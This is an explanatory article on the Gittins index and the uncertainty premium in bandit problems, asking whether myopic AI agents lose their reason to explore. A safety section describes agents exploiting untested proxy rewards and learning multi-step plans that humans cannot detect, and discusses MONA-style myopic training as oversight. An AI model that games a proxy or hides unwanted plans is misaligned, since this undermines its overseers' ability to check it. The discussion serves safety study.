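# Whether myopic or short-horizon agents are free of the uncertainty premium

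## What the uncertainty premium is and what counts as a myopic agent

The uncertainty premium is the amount by which an agent's valuation of an uncertain option exceeds the reward it expects from that option. An agent that will choose again later can have a good reason to add this premium, because trying the option now brings information that can improve its later choices. A myopic agent gives no weight to what comes later, so it seems to lack this reason. Whether it actually does depends on what "myopic" means, and AI researchers use the word in several senses.

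An agent must choose between two slot machines. One always pays 0.5 per round. The other pays either 1 or 0, and the agent doesn't know the probability that it pays 1, but its best estimate is 0.5. Which agents should prefer the unknown machine?

Suppose the unknown machine either always pays or never pays, and both are equally likely. An agent with ten rounds to play can collect 5 from the known machine. If it starts on the unknown machine, it learns after one round whether that machine pays. If it does, the agent stays and ends with 10. If it doesn't, the agent switches and ends with 4.5, so the average is 7.25. An agent with a single round to play expects 0.5 from either machine and has no reason to prefer one.

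### The premium as a price

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem and each option an arm. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good the unknown arm might be, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior after each payoff. The posterior mean is the arm's expected reward given the prior and everything the agent has observed so far. In the example it is 0.5 before the first play and either 1 or 0 afterwards. A known arm is one whose reward per round is certain.

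In *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, Chakravorty and Mahajan describe a gambler choosing between the machine with the highest posterior mean, which maximises expected reward now, and the machine with the highest posterior variance, which could raise reward later. An agent is greedy if it always chooses the machine with the highest posterior mean and gives no weight to what it would learn.

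How much an agent values future reward depends on its horizon and its discount factor. The horizon is the number of decisions, including the present one, whose rewards the agent counts. The discount factor, written γ, is the weight on reward one step later relative to reward now, so a reward n steps away has weight γⁿ. An agent with γ = 0 counts only immediate reward, so its horizon is one. Such an agent is usually called "myopic", as in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college.

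The index of an unknown arm is the known arm's payoff at which the agent is indifferent between taking the known arm and starting on the unknown one. It is usually called the Gittins index, and *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as the highest price worth paying for the chance to keep playing. The premium is the index minus the posterior mean. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, called this difference the "learning component". They proved that when two arms have the same expected immediate reward, the more uncertain one has the larger learning component, both for arms that either succeed or fail and for arms with normally distributed rewards.

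For a fixed number of rounds, Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes the price down exactly. Let μ be the arm's true mean reward, which the agent does not know. Let ν and σ² be the mean and variance of its posterior over μ, and let m be the number of rounds left. The agent pays a charge λ each time it plays and may stop whenever it likes after the first play. If τ is the number of rounds it ends up playing, the index is

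$$G(\nu,\sigma^2,m)=\max\Big\{\lambda:\ \sup_{1\le\tau\le m}\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-\lambda)\,\tau\big]\ge 0\Big\}$$

or in words, the highest charge per round at which the best stopping plan still breaks even. (The charge plays the part of the known arm's payoff, which the agent gives up every time it plays the other arm.) *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) reaches the same number from above, as the lowest charge at which the right to play is worth nothing.

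The premium comes from the product inside the expectation. The agent chooses τ based on the payoffs it sees, so it plays many rounds when μ turns out high and few when μ turns out low. The good cases therefore get more weight than the bad ones, and the agent breaks even at a charge above ν. With m = 1, τ must be 1, so the break-even charge is just ν. Lattimore notes that the index never falls below the posterior mean, and that in his normally distributed setting the gap between them does not depend on the posterior mean. An agent's premium there depends only on how uncertain it is and how many rounds remain.

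When an agent chooses between one known arm and one uncertain arm, the best policy is to play the uncertain arm as long as its index exceeds the known payoff, then switch for good. Gittins showed in 1979 that with several uncertain arms, always playing the one with the highest index is optimal if the horizon is infinite and the agent discounts geometrically. Lattimore gives counterexamples for a finite horizon without discounting, where the index is still well defined but the arm with the highest index may not be the best choice.

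### What the premium needs

Suppose the agent's payoff is linear, so that it values ten units of reward ten times as much as one unit and has no taste or distaste for risk itself. An agent with such a preference could value an uncertain arm above or below its mean even in the last round. Under this assumption, the premium has four requirements, and it is zero if any one of them is missing, as the ten-round game shows.

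1. A later decision must count. If this is the last round, or γ = 0, both machines are worth 0.5.
2. The agent must remember the result. If something wipes its memory after every round, it faces the same even odds each time and expects 5 in total whatever it plays.
3. The option's quality must persist. If the casino swaps in a fresh machine before every round, a win on the last one says nothing about the next.
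4. The information must arrive only if the agent chooses the option. If a screen shows what the unknown machine would have paid in every round, the agent can start on the known machine, watch the screen and still average 7.25.

The screen case shows that information can have value without creating a premium. The information is worth as much as before, but the agent gets it either way, so it is no reason to favour one machine over the other. Gittins and Wang include this condition when they describe the index as the expected reward adjusted upward for the possibility of resolving uncertainty by selecting that arm.

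Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) call the degree of persistence "information durability" in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*. In their example, an agent tosses one of two coins each round and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.99. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but before each new round it has a 0.99 chance of being replaced by another coin of the same sort. Seeing the second coin land heads therefore raises its chance of heads in the next round only from 0.5 to 0.505, so the best policy is to always toss the first coin.

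Thompson sampling, a widely used method, draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the best action under it. It does badly here because at least 49.5% of the time it draws the hypothesis that the second coin always lands heads, and so tosses that coin. It earns at most 75 cents a round when 99 were available. So an algorithm can keep choosing an uncertain option even when the information is worth almost nothing to it. Because the premium is a valuation, observing that an agent picks uncertain options does not establish that it assigns them a premium.

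Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, reached nearly the same list through machine learning. They asked when a system trained only to collect reward, with no bonus for novelty, would learn to explore, and proposed three conditions: recurring structure in the environment, memory, and training that credits an action with its long-run payoff. These correspond to persistence, memory and a later decision that counts. A bandit meets the remaining requirement by design, because an agent sees only the payoff of the arm it plays.

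Their test used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy with memory over many related tasks so that it learns within each new one. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to play three-armed bandits whose payoff rates stayed fixed for a random number of episodes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an all-knowing player scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the rates lasted 30 episodes on average, 0.33 when they lasted 3, and 0.04, indistinguishable from random, when they changed after every episode. Cutting the model's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also lowered its score from 0.70 to about zero.

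These figures are weaker evidence about exploration than they look, because the experimenters measured exploration mainly by total reward. When the rates change every time, there is nothing to carry over, and Thompson sampling also fell to about zero. The figures do confirm that exploring no longer increases reward once memory or persistence is removed. Removing credit for later episodes had no such effect in the bandit task, which suggests that a trained policy's habits can differ from what a rational valuation requires.

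Rentschler and Roberts use "greedy" differently, to describe a training objective with no exploration bonus. In their main runs, this objective gave each following episode a weight of 0.9. An agent that maximises it is therefore not greedy in the sense defined above, and has good reason to show an uncertainty premium.

### Three things called myopic

A myopic objective counts only the reward of the present step or the present episode, and the difference matters a great deal because an episode can contain any number of decisions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a standard reinforcement learning textbook, defines episodes as the subsequences into which some tasks naturally break, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends with a reset to a starting state, and the next begins independently of how the last one ended.

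A one-step myopic agent (γ = 0) ignores all later decisions, while a one-episode myopic agent ignores only those after the reset. If the ten rounds on the slot machines make up one episode, an agent that cares only about that episode should still start on the unknown machine and average 7.25. The uncertainty premium still applies to this agent, even though it is myopic by one common definition.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay from the online AI alignment community, shows how easily episodes and timesteps are confused. It defines "time-limited myopic" agents as those with a time discount rate of zero, meaning that they give the future no weight. (To economists, a discount rate of zero means the opposite, that the future is not discounted at all.) Its main example is a button that gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the present episode presses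 it. A reader objected in the comments that the essay begins with episodes and later speaks of timesteps. The reply was that "episode" was the right word, since episodes are normally independent and the example depends on one affecting the next.

Training is myopic when its updates credit an action only with reward from the same step or episode. That reward can still reflect the action's predicted long-term effects, as in *MONA* (2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind. In MONA, the reward for an action includes an overseer's judgement of where the action is likely to lead, but training does not reinforce the action for what happens afterwards. The aim is to keep agents from learning multi-step plans that score well but that humans would not want, even where humans cannot detect the problem.

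A trained system has myopic cognition if its own decision process gives no weight to later steps or episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* holds that myopic training might produce this kind of cognition but is not enough to ensure it, and concedes that nobody has yet said precisely what it is. Training does put some pressure on a model to be myopic. *Non-myopia stories*, another essay from the same community, points out that gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) works against behaviour that lowers short-term reward, but that this pressure ends outside training, where the model is not modified.

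An agent's behaviour is also a poor guide to whether its reasoning is myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* observes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. An agent that repeatedly picks unfamiliar arms could be gathering information for later rounds, or it could have a one-step goal of picking unfamiliar arms.

Much of the disagreement about whether myopic agents explore comes from failing to distinguish these senses of "myopic". The claim that a myopic agent has no reason to give up reward for information is correct for a one-step objective with a linear payoff. It does not carry over to an agent with a one-episode objective, or to a model that developed its own habits during myopic training. Finding that a myopically trained model explores therefore does not refute the claim about one-step objectives.

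### Why the premium matters for AI safety

Developers usually train AI systems on a proxy for what they want, such as a score or a model of human approval, and the proxy is most reliable where they have checked it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a shift in inputs and a misspecified reward among the reasons why a model that does well on its training loss may act unsafely elsewhere. Suppose an agent is unsure what its proxy will reward and places extra value on uncertain options. This premium is largest where the agent has the least data, so it draws the agent towards options where the proxy is least tested. The effect is stronger in patient agents. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, for a sufficiently patient agent, an option's Gittins index measures its highest plausible mean reward, so the agent values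 an untested option at close to its best plausible case. In a casino, exploring wastes a few rounds at worst, but an agent acting in the world may do damage while it explores. A short horizon seems like an easy way to remove its reason to explore.

An agent with an uncertainty premium of zero is indifferent to uncertainty, which is much weaker than avoiding it. A greedy agent may take either of two arms if one has a known value of 0.5 and the other is unknown with a posterior mean of 0.5. If the unknown arm's posterior mean rises to 0.51, the agent takes it every time, however little evidence supports the estimate. If the proxy overrates an untested option, a greedy agent will therefore choose it even with no interest in learning.

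## Why one remaining decision gives no premium and two or more give some

### One decision left

Suppose an agent has one choice left and a linear payoff, so that a reward of x is worth α + βx to it, with β above zero. An uncertain arm involves two layers of chance. The agent doesn't know the arm's true mean μ, and any single payoff X also scatters around μ. With ν as the posterior mean, choosing the arm is worth

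$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha+\beta X]=\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X\mid\mu]\big]=\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\mu]=\alpha+\beta\nu$$

The first step uses linearity to move the expectation onto X. The next averages the payoff for each possible μ, then averages over μ. The result depends only on the posterior's mean, ν, and not on its spread. A known arm that yields λ is worth α + βλ, so the agent is indifferent when λ = ν. The index therefore equals the posterior mean, and the premium is zero.

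The proof holds for any prior and any number of arms, including correlated arms. It assumes that utility is linear in the payoff, because the first step fails with a curved utility function. It also assumes that the agent counts nothing after this payoff, so if a later agent inherits the result and profits from it, that profit is not included in the sum.

In the last round, the greedy choice is always best, because the agent can't use anything it learns from the result. Some popular algorithms, such as Thompson sampling, don't always make that choice. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.6. Another gives either 1 or 0, and the agent considers every probability of getting 1 equally likely, so its expected reward is 0.5. Thompson sampling draws a probability at random for the uncertain arm and plays that arm if the draw is above 0.6, which happens 40% of the time. Each time it does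 this in the last round, it loses 0.1 in expected reward.

Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2018), in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, describe this as unnecessary exploration and propose a fix. They observe that drawing an arm's true mean from the posterior is like simulating infinitely many future payoffs from that arm. An agent with T rounds left can see at most T − 1 more payoffs before its final choice. Their modified algorithm therefore simulates only T − 1 payoffs per arm, updates its estimates on those, and picks the arm with the highest updated estimate. With T = 1 it simulates none and picks the arm with the highest posterior mean.

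### Two decisions left

When more than one round remains, the standard tool is a recursion that works backwards from the last round. Min and colleagues write it for any number of arms. The value of choosing an arm now is its expected payoff plus the expected value of the remaining rounds, given the beliefs the agent will hold after seeing that payoff. When no rounds remain, the value is zero.

Take two rounds, a known arm that pays λ and an uncertain arm with posterior mean ν. Write ν_X for the uncertain arm's posterior mean after the agent has seen its first payoff X. In the second round the agent will be greedy, by the proof above, so it will collect λ or the uncertain arm's current mean, whichever is larger. The two opening choices are worth

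$$Q_{\text{known}}=\lambda+\max(\lambda,\nu)$$

$$Q_{\text{uncertain}}=\nu+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\lambda,\nu_X)\big]$$

and the difference between them is

$$Q_{\text{uncertain}}-Q_{\text{known}}=(\nu-\lambda)+D,\qquad D=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\lambda,\nu_X)\big]-\max(\lambda,\nu)$$

Uncertainty enters only through the extra term, D. If the agent starts with the known arm, it bases its second choice on its present estimate. If it starts with the uncertain arm, it sees X before choosing again, so it can stay after a success and switch to the known arm after a failure.

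By Bayes' rule, the average of ν_X over all possible payoffs is exactly ν, so the agent cannot expect ν_X to exceed ν. But after seeing the payoff, it can choose the uncertain arm if ν_X is above λ and take λ otherwise, so D is never negative. D is positive exactly when one possible payoff would put the uncertain arm above λ and another would put it below, because only then can the information change the second choice.

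Under the uniform prior from the Thompson sampling example, the posterior mean after s successes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success and falls to 1/3 after one failure. Suppose a known arm pays λ, where λ is between 1/2 and 2/3. An agent that tries the uncertain arm first expects half of 2/3 plus half of λ in the second round, so D = 1/3 − λ/2.

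- If the known arm pays 0.5, there is no gap between the means and D is 0.083, so the agent starts on the uncertain arm.
- If it pays 0.55, the gap is 0.05 and D is 0.058, so the agent still starts on the uncertain arm.
- If it pays 0.6, the gap is 0.1 and D is 0.033, so the agent takes the known arm in both rounds.

In the last case the information still has some value, but less than the expected immediate reward given up to get it. Valuing information changes a choice only when D exceeds the gap between the means. D and the gap both equal 1/18 when λ = 5/9. This value of λ is the two-round index, so the premium is 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18.

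The same equation shows why two rounds always create some premium when the first payoff can shift the estimate. When λ equals ν, the gap is zero, but D is still positive because ν_X will sometimes be above ν and sometimes below it. The agent therefore strictly prefers the uncertain arm, and the known arm's payoff must exceed ν before the agent is indifferent. Further rounds can't lower the index, since an agent with more rounds can always follow the plan it would have used with fewer.

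Information also has to come early. An agent that plays the known arm first and the uncertain arm second learns just as much, but it has no choice left to improve. (An agent that discounts gives D the weight γ, which shrinks the premium without removing it unless γ is zero.)

Two linked decisions within an episode are therefore enough to give a one-episode myopic agent a premium on its opening move.

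### The price for each number of rounds

For longer horizons, reasoning about a charge per play is easier than writing out the recursion. In the version of the game where the agent pays a charge for each play and may stop at any time after the first, a plan breaks even when its expected total reward equals the charge times the expected number of plays. The highest charge at which a plan breaks even is therefore its expected total reward divided by its expected number of plays, and the index is the highest such ratio over all plans. Lattimore writes the index in this form for normally distributed payoffs, and the algebra is the same for an arm that succeeds or fails.

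With two rounds, the best plan is to play once and continue only after a success. The first play is worth 1/2. The agent makes the second play half the time, and that play is then worth 2/3.

$$\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}{1+\tfrac12}=\frac{5/6}{3/2}=\frac59$$

With three rounds, the best plan is again to stop at the first failure. The agent reaches the third play only if the first two succeed, which happens with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By then the posterior mean is 3/4.

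$$\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac34}{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13}=\frac{13/12}{11/6}=\frac{13}{22}$$

The agent does worse if it also makes the third play after a success followed by a failure. That sequence happens one time in six, and the extra play then returns 1/2 on average. An extra play raises the ratio only if it returns more than the ratio already achieved, which here is 13/22, or about 0.591. Adding this play therefore lowers the ratio to (14/12)/2 = 7/12, or about 0.583.

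| Rounds remaining | Expected reward | Expected plays | Index | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 (0.500) | 0 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 5/9 (0.556) | 0.056 |
| 3 | 13/12 | 11/6 | 13/22 (0.591) | 0.091 |
| 4 | 77/60 | 25/12 | 77/125 (0.616) | 0.116 |

The agent's beliefs about the uncertain arm are the same in every row, and only the number of rounds differs. Suppose the known arm pays 0.58. With three rounds left, the agent should start on the uncertain arm, which gives an expected total of 1.76, against 1.74 for the known arm. With two rounds left, it should take the known arm, which gives 1.16, against 1.12 for starting on the uncertain one. An observer who saw only these two choices might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more cautious or changed its mind about the uncertain arm.

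Each added round raises the premium by less than the one before. At five rounds the best plan also changes, because the agent should sometimes stay after a loss. If it has won three times and then lost, its posterior mean is 2/3, which is above the five-round index of 89/140 (0.636), so it should stay for the last play. Staying after a win is a more robust rule. Berry (1972), in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, proved this "stay-on-a-winner" rule for two independent arms and a fixed number of plays. If an arm was the right choice and it wins, it is the right choice again.

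The premium depends on how fast the agent can learn as well as on how many rounds it has. The unknown machine in the earlier ten-round game also had a posterior mean of 1/2, but one play removed all uncertainty about it. By the same ratio, its index is m/(m + 1) with m rounds left. That is 10/11 with ten rounds and 2/3 with two, compared with 5/9 for the uniform-prior arm with two rounds. With one round left, both arms have an index of exactly 1/2.

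### The one-armed problem

Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the general problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who wanted to use an experiment's early results to guide the rest of it. The problem had a reputation for being nearly impossible to solve. Jacko quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle, who recalled that it drained Allied analysts' energy so much during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it on Germany as intellectual sabotage.

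Bradt, Johnson and Karlin (1956), in *On Sequential Designs for Maximizing the Sum of n Observations*, simplified the problem by taking one of the two arms as known, which gives the "one-armed bandit" worked through above. Lattimore credits them with showing that an index rule is optimal in this case and that the index depends only on the rounds remaining and the posterior.

The problem is tractable because playing the known arm teaches the agent nothing. If the agent prefers the known arm now, it will have the same beliefs next round and one fewer round left. The uncertain arm will be no more attractive than it was, so the agent never goes back to it. The agent therefore only has to decide when to stop playing the uncertain arm.

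According to Jacko, later work split into schools that weigh learning against earning differently. One, following Berry, mostly studied a fixed number of rounds, where the length of the horizon determines the weight on learning. Another, following Gittins, mostly studied endless play with discounting, where the discount factor determines that weight.

The finite-horizon Gittins index gives each arm in a problem with several arms the price it would have in the one-armed problem. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* explains that this takes much less computation than the exact solution, because pricing an arm involves only the possible beliefs about that arm, while the exact solution tracks every combination of beliefs about all the arms. In that paper, the index strategy was feasible for horizons of up to 1,000 rounds when arms either succeed or fail and the prior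 is uniform.

### How the premium grows over long horizons

In the table, going from one round to four raised the premium from nothing to 0.116. Lattimore worked out how it behaves over hundreds or thousands of rounds when both the prior and the payoffs are normally distributed and the payoffs have a variance of 1. With posterior mean ν, posterior standard deviation σ and m rounds left, he writes the index as

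$$G=\nu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\beta}$$

and proves that β lies between two bounds:

$$c\,\min\left\{\frac{m}{(\log m)^{3/2}},\ \frac{m\sigma^2}{(\log m\sigma^2)^{1/2}}\right\}\ \le\ \beta\ \le\ \frac{m}{(\log m)^{3/2}}$$

Here c is a fixed positive constant, and any logarithm below 1 is replaced by 1. If we ignore the logarithms in the denominators, the premium is about σ√(2 log m).

This form follows from a rough argument. Suppose the agent pays a charge that exceeds the posterior mean by p. Usually the arm is not worth the charge, and an agent that learns this quickly loses about p. Occasionally the true mean is above the charge, and the agent profits for up to m rounds. For a normal distribution, the chance of this falls off like exp(−p²/2σ²). The expected loss and gain balance when m times this chance is about 1, which gives p ≈ σ√(2 log m).

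The correction (log m)^{3/2} comes from two effects left out of this argument, both of which lower the charge the agent should accept. An arm that beats a high charge usually beats it only slightly, and the loss from a bad arm grows with the charge.

Lattimore found that the lower bound approximates the exact index well when c is set to 1/4 and β is never allowed to fall below 1. For σ = 1, this gives a premium of about 1.36 with 100 rounds left, 2.29 with 1,000 and 3.00 with 10,000, compared with 3.03, 3.72 and 4.29 from the uncorrected formula. With either formula, each tenfold increase in the horizon adds less than the last, although without discounting the premium has no upper limit.

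The approximation is much worse for short horizons. It gives a premium of zero with ten rounds left, but Lattimore's exact figure for only two rounds is 0.195. With two rounds left, the premium is about 0.28 times the standard deviation of the change one payoff will make to the agent's estimate. If σ² falls from 1 to 1/2, the premium falls to 0.113.

The second term in the lower bound, which contains mσ², reflects the time that learning takes. If an agent starts with a flat prior and has played an arm n times, its posterior variance is 1/n, so mσ² is the number of rounds left divided by the number already played. When that ratio is small, the agent can gather little new evidence compared with what it already has, and it has little time to use the new evidence.

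As the last round approaches, the index therefore falls towards the posterior mean, which for a flat prior is the average of the payoffs so far. The premium shrinks because σ falls as the agent learns and because m falls whether or not the agent learns anything, so even an arm it has never tried loses its entire premium by the last round.

### Exploration bonuses that ignore the end

Many bandit algorithms add a bonus to uncertain arms without working out what the information is worth. The best known is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". It scores each arm by its average payoff plus a margin for how far that average might be too low, then plays the arm with the highest score. In the version that Lattimore tested, arm i scores

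$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}}$$

in round t, where μ̂ᵢ is the arm's average payoff so far and Tᵢ is the number of times the algorithm has played it. The number of rounds remaining does not appear. While the algorithm leaves an arm alone, Tᵢ stays the same and log t keeps rising, so the arm's bonus grows right up to the end.

In a 1,000-round game with two arms, if UCB has played one arm only ten times, that arm's bonus is 0.96 in round 100 and 1.18 in round 1,000, when no later rounds remain in which to use what UCB learns. The other arm, played 989 times by then, has a bonus of 0.12. UCB would therefore pick the rarely played arm in the last round even if its average payoff were a full point lower. An agent following the finite-horizon index would pick the arm with the higher average payoff.

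A system that runs UCB can therefore still choose an uncertain arm in a final round, where the premium is zero. This doesn't contradict the one-step proof, because UCB does not maximise expected reward over the rounds that remain. Its designers wanted a rule that performs well however long play continues.

Ignoring the horizon also reduces reward. Lattimore compared the algorithms by their regret, the expected shortfall against always playing the best arm, in games of 1,000 and 10,000 rounds with two, five and ten arms. In the worst cases, the finite-horizon index strategy had significantly less regret than both UCB and Thompson sampling. He attributes part of the practical advantage of algorithms that use the horizon to their shrinking bonuses, which let them exploit what they have learned more aggressively.

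Lattimore proved that, for any given set of arms, the regret of the index strategy with a flat prior grows only logarithmically with the horizon, which is the same kind of guarantee UCB has. This needed proof because, with a shrinking bonus, an agent that has been unlucky with the best arm might never return to it. The proof relies on the strategy exploring enough in the first half of the game that the smaller bonuses in the second half do little harm.

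### Several uncertain arms

When every arm is uncertain, each has its own premium, and only the differences between premiums affect the choice. In Lattimore's setting, two arms with the same posterior variance have the same premium, so an agent following the index picks the arm with the higher mean, as a greedy agent would. Nobody could detect a premium from that choice, even a large one.

In some problems the greedy choice is best however many rounds remain. Feldman (1962), in *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, studied an agent that knows the payoff distributions of both arms but not which arm has which. He proved that it should always choose the arm that is more likely to be the better one. A plausible explanation is that the agent doesn't have to give up reward to learn, because finding out which distribution one arm has also reveals which the other has.

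Kelley (1974), in *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, studied a wider class of problems, in which each of two hypotheses assigns a success rate to each arm. He found the exact conditions on those four rates under which the greedy policy is optimal, but they don't always hold. The earlier ten-round game belongs to this class. If its known machine paid 0.6 instead of 0.5, a greedy agent would stay on that machine and average 6, while an agent that tried the unknown machine first would average 7.7.

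When an agent has more than one decision left, information from one choice can change a later one, but this is not guaranteed. The agent must also have an arm that is informative enough, and close enough to the best arm in expected reward, to be worth trying.

The index strategy can also be suboptimal when there are several uncertain arms and a fixed number of rounds. A counterexample from Lattimore has only two rounds. The first arm has posterior mean 0 and variance 1, and the second has variance 1/2. The index strategy plays the second arm first if its mean is above about 0.082, but the best strategy does so only if its mean is above about 0.116.

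Suppose the second arm's mean is 0.1, which falls between the two thresholds. An agent that learned nothing would expect 0.1 in the final round. Opening with the first arm raises that by 0.235, because its payoff may reveal that it is much better than it looked. Opening with the second raises it by 0.118. The difference of 0.117 exceeds the 0.1 that the agent gives up in the opening round by choosing the arm with the lower mean. The expected total is therefore 0.335 if the agent opens with the first arm and 0.318 if it opens with the second, so the index strategy is wrong to open with the second.

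The index gives the wrong answer because it values each arm separately, against a known arm with a fixed payoff. In the actual game, an agent that gets poor results from one arm has to switch to the other, and in the last round that arm is worth only its posterior mean, with no premium left.

In practice the errors seem to be small. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* compared the index strategy with the exact optimum on two arms that succeed or fail, for horizons of up to 70 rounds, and found that their average regret was very close. Lattimore found the two almost indistinguishable with normally distributed payoffs and 2,000 rounds. Both tests used only two arms, so they are weaker evidence about larger problems.

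The one-step result does not depend on the index. With one round left, the recursion gives every arm a value equal to its posterior mean, however many uncertain arms the agent has.

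## How far a low discount factor removes the premium

Lowering γ lowers the premium, but how far it falls depends on the option as well as on γ.

### The discounted premium with two rounds

Take an uncertain arm that pays either 1 or 0, known as a Bernoulli arm. Let p be the agent's probability that the next play succeeds, ν the posterior mean now, and ν₊ the posterior mean after one success. (For payoffs of 1 and 0, p and ν are the same number.) With two rounds left, the best plan is again to play once and continue only after a success. The second play now has weight γ, and so does the charge the agent pays for it. The highest charge at which this plan breaks even is

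$$G=\frac{\nu+\gamma\,p\,\nu_+}{1+\gamma\,p}$$

and subtracting ν gives the premium:

$$G-\nu=\frac{\gamma\,p\,(\nu_+-\nu)}{1+\gamma\,p}$$

For the uniform prior, p is 1/2 and one success raises the mean from 1/2 to 2/3. The premium is then γ/(12 + 6γ), or about γ/12 when γ is small. At γ = 1 it equals the undiscounted figure of 1/18.

The premium reaches zero only at γ = 0, but at low γ it is too small to change most choices. At γ = 0.1 the premium is 0.008, so an agent starts on the uncertain arm if the known arm gives a reward of 0.505 and on the known arm if it gives 0.51. A greedy agent takes the known arm in both cases, so the two agents differ only when the expected rewards are within 0.008 of each other.

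Besides depending on γ, the premium is proportional to ν₊ − ν, the amount by which one success would raise the estimate. If a machine is equally likely to always pay or never pay, a success raises the estimate from 1/2 to 1, and the premium is about γ/4, three times as large.

### Indices for unlimited play

With unlimited rounds, an agent that discounts can still put a finite price on an arm. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, finds the price by trial. He picks a charge λ and works out the value V of an arm whose current mean is ν:

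$$V=\max\big\{\nu-\lambda+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}],\ 0\big\}$$

The zero is the value of quitting, and V_next is V after the agent has updated on the next payoff. If V is positive, the charge is below the index, so he raises the charge. If V is zero, he lowers it. Each trial halves the interval that contains the index. A computer cannot follow the recursion forever, so he stops it after N rounds and assumes that the agent learns nothing after that.

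For the uniform prior and a low γ, a simpler plan comes close to the same answer. Suppose the agent plays until its first failure and then quits. Its probability of reaching play number k is 1/k, and its expected reward from that play, counting the chance of never reaching it, is 1/(k + 1). Dividing total discounted reward by total discounted plays gives

$$\frac{\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}/(k+1)}{\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}/k}=\frac1\gamma+\frac1{\ln(1-\gamma)}=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{12}+\frac{\gamma^2}{24}+\dots$$

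The first correction is again γ/12, so for a very impatient agent unlimited play is worth hardly more than one extra round. This plan gives 0.509 at γ = 0.1, matching the exact index to three decimals, and 0.557 at γ = 0.5, where the exact index is 0.559. The values differ slightly because an agent with a long enough run of successes should continue after a failure.

The table gives the exact indices for the uniform-prior arm. The jackpot arm in the last two columns has a 0.01 probability of paying 1,000 in every round and otherwise never pays, so its posterior mean is 10.

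| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Uniform-prior index | Premium | Jackpot index | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.509 | 0.009 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.524 | 0.024 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.559 | 0.059 | 19.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.621 | 0.121 | 38.8 | 28.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.703 | 0.203 | 91.7 | 81.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.870 | 0.370 | 502.5 | 492.5 |

The index rises with the discount factor γ in every row. Chakravorty and Mahajan credit Frank Kelly with proving that a Bernoulli arm's index never falls as γ rises.

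Experience lowers the premium even if γ stays the same. *Gittens Index* (2019), an entry on Statistics.com, reprints values from Gittins's 1979 paper for γ = 0.75. An arm with a uniform prior has an index of 0.6211. After one success and one failure, the posterior mean is 1/2 again, but the index is only 0.5760. After two of each, the mean is still 1/2 and the index is 0.5554, so four plays have cut the premium from 0.121 to 0.055.

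### Why a small γ does not cap the premium

The jackpot arm is easy to price because one play reveals everything. If the arm pays J in every round with probability q and otherwise nothing, its index is

$$G=\frac{qJ}{1-(1-q)\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.1 this gives 10/0.901, or about 11.1. An agent that weights the next round a tenth as much as this one would still turn down a certain 11 per round to try an arm with an expected payoff of 10. The premium of 1.1 is about 125 times the uniform-prior arm's premium at the same γ.

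Part of this difference comes from the units. If every payoff on the uniform-prior arm were 1,000 times as large, its premium at γ = 0.1 would be about 9. But the jackpot arm's premium is also larger relative to its mean, 11% compared with 1.8%, because the jackpot, though rare, is a hundred times the mean, and the agent keeps collecting it once it is found.

The premium is limited if payoffs are never negative. The agent's expected discounted reward cannot exceed ν/(1 − γ), the expected reward from playing forever, and it must pay the charge at least once, so the index is at most ν/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.1 the premium is therefore at most 11% of the mean, and the jackpot arm comes close to that limit.

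If payoffs can be negative, that limit no longer holds. Suppose an arm pays either +1,000 in every round or −1,000 in every round, with equal odds. Its mean is 0, but its index at γ = 0.1 is 52.6. A greedy agent would choose a known arm that pays 50 per round over this one, but an agent with γ = 0.1 would try the uncertain arm, despite an even chance of losing 1,000 in the first round. Trying it gives up an expected 50 in that round, but half the time the agent gains an extra 950 in every later round. The later rounds have weights of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which total 1/9, so the expected gain is half of 950/9, or 52.8.

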